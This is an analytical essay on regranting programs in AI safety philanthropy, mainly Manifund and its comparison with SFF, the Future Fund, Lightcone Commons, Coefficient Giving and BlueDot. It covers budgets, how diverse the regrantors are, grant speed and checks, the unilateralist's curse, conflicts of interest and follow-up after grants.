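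Waiting longer would be of limited help, because most regrantors make few grants. In the 2025 cycle, the 12 regrantors in the table who made grants made a median of eight. Suppose 10% of a gifted regrantor's grants become big successes, compared with 5% of an ordinary regrantor's, and each makes ten grants. The gifted regrantor has a 65% chance of at least one success, and the ordinary one has a 40% chance. If a program has equal numbers of both and tops up everyone with a success, nearly four in ten top-ups go to ordinary regrantors.

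Over several years, regrantors' budgets at Manifund seem only loosely related to their results. Becker's total rose sevenfold after the early grants to ChinaTalk and Long. Hubinger, who backed Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Apollo Research, made no grants in the 2025 cycle, perhaps for lack of time. Nobody seems to have lost a place because of poor grants. Manifund says it would gladly have every past regrantor back, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb", a joke persona from Twitter that left the program in 2023. But its wish list, which is supposed to favor people with good records, omits Hobbhahn, Mangla and Bates, as well as the three who made no grants. Manifund may have left them out for reasons unrelated to their grantmaking.

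Outsiders can't check how top-ups worked in 2025 because the dashboard lists grants but not starting budgets. Mangla's four grants total exactly $100,000, and Mangla's profile shows an empty account, so that budget probably started at the minimum and never grew. Nanda gave away four and a half times as much. He may have started with a larger budget, earned top-ups, or attracted a donor who asked for him by name.

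Donors could also have rewarded regrantors directly, but in 2023 Becker noticed only Cullen O'Keefe doing so, and he gave mostly to Becker's own budget. This left the decision with Manifund's staff.

Unlike SFF's formula, staff who read the public write-ups can give regrantors extra credit for finding projects that nobody else would have funded. But Manifund's staff also choose the regrantors and use their successes to raise money, so they have reason to judge them favorably. Manifund could let donors check these judgments by publishing each regrantor's starting budget and a sentence or two on why it grew.

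### How narrow the pool is

Manifund describes regranting as "a decentralizing force" that starts new independent organizations instead of concentrating talent in AI companies and large charities. Whether regranting decentralizes decisions depends on how different the regrantors are from one another and from the people who already control the money.

The first ten regrantors for 2025 have ties to one another, although no two listed the same employer. Mangla has since become chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, where Larsen is a researcher, and together they supplied $70,000 of the $80,000 for the acausal research. Nanda, Kidd and Chen each gave $5,000 to the AI Futures Project's forecasting work. Thiergart, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had been involved in projects that earlier regrantors funded. METR, MATS, Constellation and the AI Futures Project are all in Berkeley, California.

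Mentoring creates further ties, such as the one between Hubinger and Jesse Hoogland that led to the Timaeus grant. An equally able researcher who never got into a program like MATS has no mentor with a regranting budget.

The 2026 wish list repeats the pattern, with six of its 34 people working at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. None is listed as an OpenAI employee, although Manifund had named all three companies a year earlier when explaining the coverage it wanted. At least 19 of the 34 had already given or received money through Manifund's regranting. The category for people with unusual networks has one member, Noah Birnbaum, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, which also employs the former regrantor Rachel Weinberg. Manifund concedes that the list "could use more of this" and says it wants people from other countries, fields and age groups.

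Manifund's best defense against the critic is that its regrantors hold different opinions even though they know one another. They include Michael Trazzi, who organizes protests against the race to build AI, and Abramovitch, who works at Mechanize. The two disagree sharply about what AI companies should do. Manifund does not disqualify people for being controversial, and a budget gives them more independence than a committee seat would. This is a stronger defense than Chen's point about PauseAI, because giving a group's supporters their own budget is a much bigger step than handling the group's money.

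A narrow pool of regrantors can still fund projects that the largest funder won't. Larsen supported acausal research, noting that Open Philanthropy did not fund it. He admitted that the team might well make no progress and that any progress might not be helpful. Few institutions would approve a grant on those terms. Regranting did widen the range of funded projects here, though it did so through people whom Open Philanthropy's staff could easily have asked for advice.

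Some narrowness is also unavoidable because AI safety is a small field, and the people who can judge its research have mostly worked with or trained one another. The Future Fund openly looked for regrantors who shared its values, and Manifund did the same in 2023. An outsider would bring new leads but might not recognize a weak proposal. Still, a group of regrantors who hear about projects from the same sources is less valuable than a group of the same size with different sources.

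Decentralization also depends on how much money each regrantor controls. Four people decided 60% of the 2025 cycle's spending. Nanda and Perez, who both work for leading AI companies, decided 28%, which is in tension with the aim of shifting influence away from those companies. Having twelve people who each act alone is still more decentralized than a foundation where two people can approve a grant, but equal budgets would have spread the decisions further.

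Manifund could widen the pool at little cost. If it raises the $2 million it hopes for, paying for all 34 pots on the wish list would leave $300,000. That would fund six more pots of $50,000, which Manifund could reserve for applicants with no previous connection to it or its regrantors. Becker joined after an open call in 2023, although Chen already knew Becker from the fellowship.

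## What speed costs in accountability

Donors who delegate budgets to regrantors get money to grantees faster, but usually with less checking. The tables below compare the regranting programs with two slower funders and two fast ones that have no regrantors. One of the fast funders is BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. Its *Rapid Grants* describes a program that offers individuals up to $20,000. The other is JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF).

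| Program | Time promised or advertised | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrants | None | Staff usually answered within 72 hours |
| SFF Speculation Grants | A week at the earliest, no deadline | Payment within a month of approval for most organizations |
| Lightspeed venture grants | Decision within 14 days | Disputed, with some waits of 23 days or more |
| Lightcone Commons direct grants | Partial funding within one or two weeks, in later rounds | None yet |
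| Manifund regrants | Payment within a week of the recommendation, if urgent | No average |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Its successor has not set a target | Median decision in 29 days, January 2022 to April 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving | Investigation of one to three months, approval in one to two weeks | Median of 22 days from approval to payment for individuals, 2024 |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Decision in about 5 days | Average decision in 5 days |
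| AISTOF | None | None |

| Program | Checks before the grant | Checks after the grant | What the public can see | Operating cost as a share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | Staff screened for harm and conflicts | Planned review never appeared | Grants, without the regrantor's name | No figure |
| SFF | One Speculator decides, SFF can decline | The next round's evaluators value the grant | Grants, without the Speculator's name | No figure |
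| Lightspeed | One person decided | The panel valued the grant | Not clear | Up to about 6% |
| Lightcone Commons | The funder chooses, from full review to none | The next round refunds the grantor or doesn't | A report on the first round | 5% fee, less for the largest funders |
| Manifund | Staff check legality and mission, and can veto | Some grantees post reports | Regrantor, recipient, amount and usually reasons | 5% requested from donors |
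| Long-Term Future Fund | Several managers scored each proposal | Not clear | A grants database, few recent reports | No figure |
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator, a colleague, then the organization that pays | Check-ins, often every six months | Many of its grants | No figure |
| BlueDot | Staff decide, then run checks before paying | Completion report within 60 days | Totals and examples | No figure |
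| AISTOF | Zhang decides | Not clear | Grants made through Manifund, totals for the rest | No figure |

The programs measure their times from different starting points, which makes some look faster than they are. BlueDot counts from the application, while Manifund counts from the regrantor's recommendation, so Manifund's one-week figure excludes the time the regrantor took to notice the project and decide. Someone whose proposal no regrantor reads can wait indefinitely.

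The stages in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* add up to an expected wait of two to four months for an individual, from the start of an investigation to payment. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, though its 12-day approval of $10 million was probably exceptional, since the money was for an institute led by a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

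Like regranting programs, the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time judges, but it was slower. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* describes the fund as unable to reliably answer urgent applications in time. The mean response time over the fund's history was 54 days, nearly twice the recent median, because a few applicants waited much longer than the rest. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, so applications probably spent most of the wait in a queue. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds, which housed the fund, gave priority to registered charities and asked individuals to allow extra time.

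Operating costs are hard to compare because most funders don't publish them. Lightspeed's 6% figure includes evaluators' fees and staff time, with every hour valued at Habryka's rate. The 5% that Manifund and Lightcone Commons charge or request is a fee that may not cover their full costs. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving has 70 staff working on AI safety and gave about $400 million in 226 grants in 2025. If each person costs $250,000 a year, staffing costs are about 4% of the money granted, or $77,000 per grant. Regranting therefore isn't clearly cheaper per dollar granted. Its advantage is in small grants, since a large foundation could easily spend more than $5,000 evaluating a $5,000 grant.

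### Where the speed comes from

A funder can move quickly because it already has the money, has a fiscal sponsor ready to pay, uses a short application form, lets one person decide, or reviews each grant lightly. Only the last two reduce accountability much.

Legal and administrative work can delay payment of a Coefficient Giving grant by weeks, but it almost never changes the decision to fund it. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit, 50 for a US university and 76 for a university abroad. This work accounted for the 54-day difference between a US nonprofit and a foreign university. Coefficient Giving eventually pays more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves.

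A sponsor used to unusual payments saves much of this time and also affects which projects get considered. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's outgoing head wrote that many of the most exciting grants, including those to individuals, companies and work close to policy, had also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. Over time, the charity's limits had influenced what the fund's head was willing to consider. Manifund routinely handles grants to individuals and companies, so a regrantor has less reason to avoid them.

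A regrantor who already holds the money can still ask hard questions before making a firm offer, so having it early doesn't weaken review. The donor does lose the chance to refuse a particular grant, but that comes from delegating the decision and would happen even if the money arrived later.

Short forms mainly save applicants' time. Coefficient Giving's typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time, whereas an application for one of BlueDot's Rapid Grants takes 15 minutes. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 of these grants, an average of about $3,200. At $50 an hour, 20 hours would cost an applicant $1,000, nearly a third of the average grant. A short form leaves later reviewers with less to read, but a funder can make up for this by asking for a report afterwards, as BlueDot does.

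Letting one person approve a grant removes the second review, which is the check most likely to stop a friend's weak project, and may save only a few days. The Future Fund's staff usually screened a regrant within 72 hours, and Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval needed at least two people. A program with a short queue and a sponsor ready to pay could add a second reviewer and still be fast.

Lighter review makes sense when the sums are small, because there is little point in spending a day investigating a request for a few hundred dollars. According to BlueDot's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, its first 77 rapid grants averaged about $650, and most paid for computing and access to AI models. BlueDot takes longer over larger requests. Its *Grants* lists about four weeks for media and seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

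BlueDot also makes grants quickly without regrantors. It caps the size of each grant. Because it favors people from its own courses and others active in the field, its staff often already know some of what a regrantor would know. But they still depend on people applying, while a regrantor can approach someone who hasn't thought of applying, as Becker did with Robert Long.

AISTOF is closer to a single regrantor with a very large budget. Manifold Markets (2025), in a draft since marked out of date, described it as having no application; either Zhang or the project might make the first contact. By 2026 it had raised more than $30 million and committed over 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. The public can look up $4.6 million of that, which went to 46 projects through Manifund. Zhang is also one of SFF's Speculators, according to Schmidt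 Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, so an applicant whom Zhang turns down may have lost access to two of the field's fast sources of funding. AISTOF's donors can stop giving if they dislike the results, but outsiders have much less information to judge it by than they have for a Manifund regrantor with a hundredth of the money.

### The unilateralist's curse

Relying on one person's judgment becomes riskier as more people hold budgets. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do good. A harmful action will happen if just one person overestimates its value badly enough. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the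 item's value.

If each of N regrantors independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten regrantors and a 5% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

A program could require two regrantors to approve each grant, or have its staff screen projects for harm. The table is based on the assumption that the staff catch 80% of harmful projects.

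| Regrantors who consider the project | One approval is enough | Two approvals needed | One approval and a staff screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 8% |
| 40 | 87% | 60% | 17% |

With ten regrantors, requiring two approvals works about as well as the screen. With forty, about as many as SFF has Speculators, requiring two approvals does little, because a group that large will often include two people who make the same mistake. The screen still stops four out of five harmful projects.

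Only regrantors who consider the project count toward N. If only one regrantor hears about it, the chance of a mistake is 5% however many regrantors the program has. The unilateralist's curse mostly affects proposals that every regrantor can see and proposals whose applicants ask one regrantor after another until someone agrees.

The formula also assumes that regrantors make their mistakes independently. Many of Manifund's regrantors know one another and read one another's comments, so a persuasive pitch is likely to fool several of them at once. If all ten always agreed, the chance of funding a harmful project would fall from 40% to 5%, but requiring a second approval would not lower it further. Screening by staff from the same circle would also catch fewer than 80% of the mistakes.

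Requiring a second regrantor's approval or adding a staff screen would stop some good grants. Suppose an unusual but excellent project has a 20% chance of impressing each of ten regrantors, independently of the others. It has an 89% chance of getting funded if it needs one approval and a 62% chance if it needs two. If it needs one approval and must also pass a staff screen that wrongly rejects one good project in ten, the chance is 80%.

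The loss from requiring two approvals would be greater, because many good regrants depend on something only one person knows. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, 63 of the 88 funded projects had a single regrantor. Each would have needed a second to get funded, and one who agreed as a favor would have added little protection. Screening does less damage if staff look only for serious harm. If they also reject whatever might embarrass the program, they will turn down some of the controversial projects that regranting is supposed to reach.

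Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, the project has a 27% chance of being stopped. This supports Lightcone Commons' decision not to let funders block one another's grants, and suggests that one person should be responsible for a screen.

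Regrantors can reduce the risk themselves by sharing what they know and being more cautious when others have had the same opportunity. In one of the paper's models, projects are harmful as often as they are good, and the errors in each person's estimates vary as much as the projects' true values do. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is positive. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people can act, and to one standard deviation when four can.

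A regrantor can't do this calculation, but can ask how many others have seen the proposal and turned it down. Manifund doesn't record refusals, so its regrantors may not be able to tell a proposal that nine people rejected from one that nobody opened. A private log of refusals, with a sentence explaining each one, would help without slowing any grant.

Bostrom and colleagues concede, as an objection to their own advice, that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their paper. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have discouraged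 independent action so strongly that the curse only moved it closer to the right level.

That reply fits AI safety funding well. One foundation supplies much of the money, and panels or committees allocate much of the rest, so unusual projects already struggle to get funded. Letting a few people ignore the consensus is probably an improvement when the worst likely outcome is a wasted $20,000, but it is dangerous when a project could do lasting harm, for example by publishing a method that helps people make biological weapons. Declining to renew the grant wouldn't undo that harm, so the risk justifies a second opinion even if the grant is tiny.

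### Conflicts of interest

A regrantor can judge friends, former students and colleagues better than a stranger could, but also has more reason to want them to succeed.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and mentees. The legal team can then require the investigator to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

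Manifund treats one of these relationships, mentorship, as an advantage. In its 2025 advice to regrantors, Manifund said it was less excited by a grant from Evan Hubinger to MATS than by grants to the people he mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. Hubinger's support for Timaeus, led by someone he had mentored, shows why Manifund likes such grants. At Coefficient Giving, he would have had to declare the relationship, and the lawyers might have asked someone else to assess the project. The grant could still have gone ahead, just as Joel Becker's decision to hand the far-UVC proposal to another regrantor did not end that proposal.

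In a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, the Long-Term Future Fund expected to give much of its money to people its managers already knew. It therefore wanted few conflicts of interest to block a grant or exclude a manager, and aimed to be very open about them instead. Disclosure is a reasonable safeguard in a small field if someone who hears about the conflict can still object. The fund had other managers who could object before the money went out. When a single regrantor chooses the grant, the program's staff have to do this.

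The regranting programs' own conflict-of-interest rules are less thorough. The Future Fund screened regrants for conflicts, and SFF ignores an evaluator's numbers when valuing that person's own early grant. Lightcone Commons leaves conflicts to whoever funds the grantor. The rules on Manifund's website cover regrantors who fund their own projects but don't mention friends, housemates or employers. Many regrantors disclose these relationships anyway, as Becker did with Long, but donors shouldn't have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

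Money can create conflicts too. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers decided to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, where some of them would also work. Lightcone waived its 5% fees, worth about $100,000 on the fund's planned contribution of roughly $2 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver removed the financial incentive, but the managers were still sending donors' money to a platform that one of their colleagues had founded.

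Regrantors who work at AI companies have a conflict of interest peculiar to this field, because some of the best AI safety projects assess their employers. Two of the three regrantors who backed Apollo Research in 2023, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic. Apollo has since tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Nothing suggests that the grants affected its findings, and most of its early money came from other funders. But a group that relied on such grants would have a reason to avoid upsetting the regrantors' employer. An employee may also be more comfortable supporting an evaluator the company works with than a group that campaigns against it.

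This conflict will matter more if Manifund persuades company employees to fund part of their own budgets, as it hopes to, since much of their wealth is likely to be in company shares. People also move between the companies and the groups that assess them. Becker has gone from testing models at METR to working at Anthropic, according to Manifund's wish list. Excluding these employees would waste some of the best technical judgment available. Manifund could instead require them to disclose their shareholdings and bar them from supplying most of the money for any group that assesses their employer.

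### Secret or public regrantors

Manifund tells the public who approved each grant, while the Future Fund and SFF chose not to.

Supporters of secrecy worry that applicants will flatter regrantors or tailor projects to them if they know who has money. In a discussion of the Future Fund's policy, one defender imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to design a project the regrantor couldn't resist. A former grantmaker had reportedly left the job partly because of the flattery. Secrecy also lets regrantors turn people down without starting an argument, because few people know they could have made a grant.

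When a program keeps its regrantors' identities secret, people who already know them usually find out anyway, so secrecy keeps out strangers much more effectively than friends. It also rewards spending time in Berkeley in the hope of meeting a regrantor, and it makes favoritism harder to notice because outsiders can't connect a grant to the friendship behind it.

Publicity lets other people judge the regrantor, and Manifund argues from the case of Timaeus that it also helps other funders. An anonymous endorsement would have been worth much less in that case, because it mattered that Hubinger understood the research. But publicity also discourages candor, since a regrantor who has to keep working with a grantee is unlikely to write that the project is mediocre but cheap.

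A program could keep its regrantors anonymous before they make grants and name them afterward, since the arguments for secrecy mostly concern the first period and the arguments for publicity the second. One reader of the Future Fund's update suggested that regrantors anonymously describe what they were looking for and attach an application form, which would let strangers reach them without giving applicants a list of people to flatter. The Future Fund's budgets were due to expire after six months, and it could then have published who had approved each grant. SFF would find this harder because its Speculators keep their budgets from year to year, but it could name those who leave.

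Some grants need to stay private for the recipient's sake. EA Funds announced in 2026 that the fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund will leave these grants out of its public database but include them in the totals of its quarterly reports. Readers will therefore know how much money went to these projects, even though they can't examine them.

### What happens after a bad grant

Regrantors don't have to repay money they spend badly. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, the person who made a grant usually gets a smaller budget if the next round's evaluators dislike it. Those evaluations happen too early to penalize anyone for a project that proves harmful years later.

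Manifund calls its regrantors directly responsible for the quality of their grants, but has no fixed penalty for a poor grant. It can decline to increase a regrantor's budget or to invite them back. In practice, most of the pressure comes from colleagues who can read the grant page. This pressure works better on a young researcher hoping to be taken seriously than on someone famous and busy, who may hardly notice the criticism.

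Professional grantmakers have more to lose than regrantors because grantmaking is their job. Coefficient Giving says that failing to disclose a potential conflict of interest may count as a performance issue. But few funders would want to punish an honest misjudgment, because grantmakers who feared every failure would stop backing uncertain projects.

Regranting programs could therefore gain more from following up on grants than from toughening penalties. Coefficient Giving's investigators commonly contact grantees every six months, though some of its smaller grants get no check-in. Manifund could send each project a few questions one year after payment and post the answers beside the regrantor's original reasons. At half an hour per project, this would take about 44 hours for the 88 projects in the 2025 cycle, and it wouldn't delay any payments.
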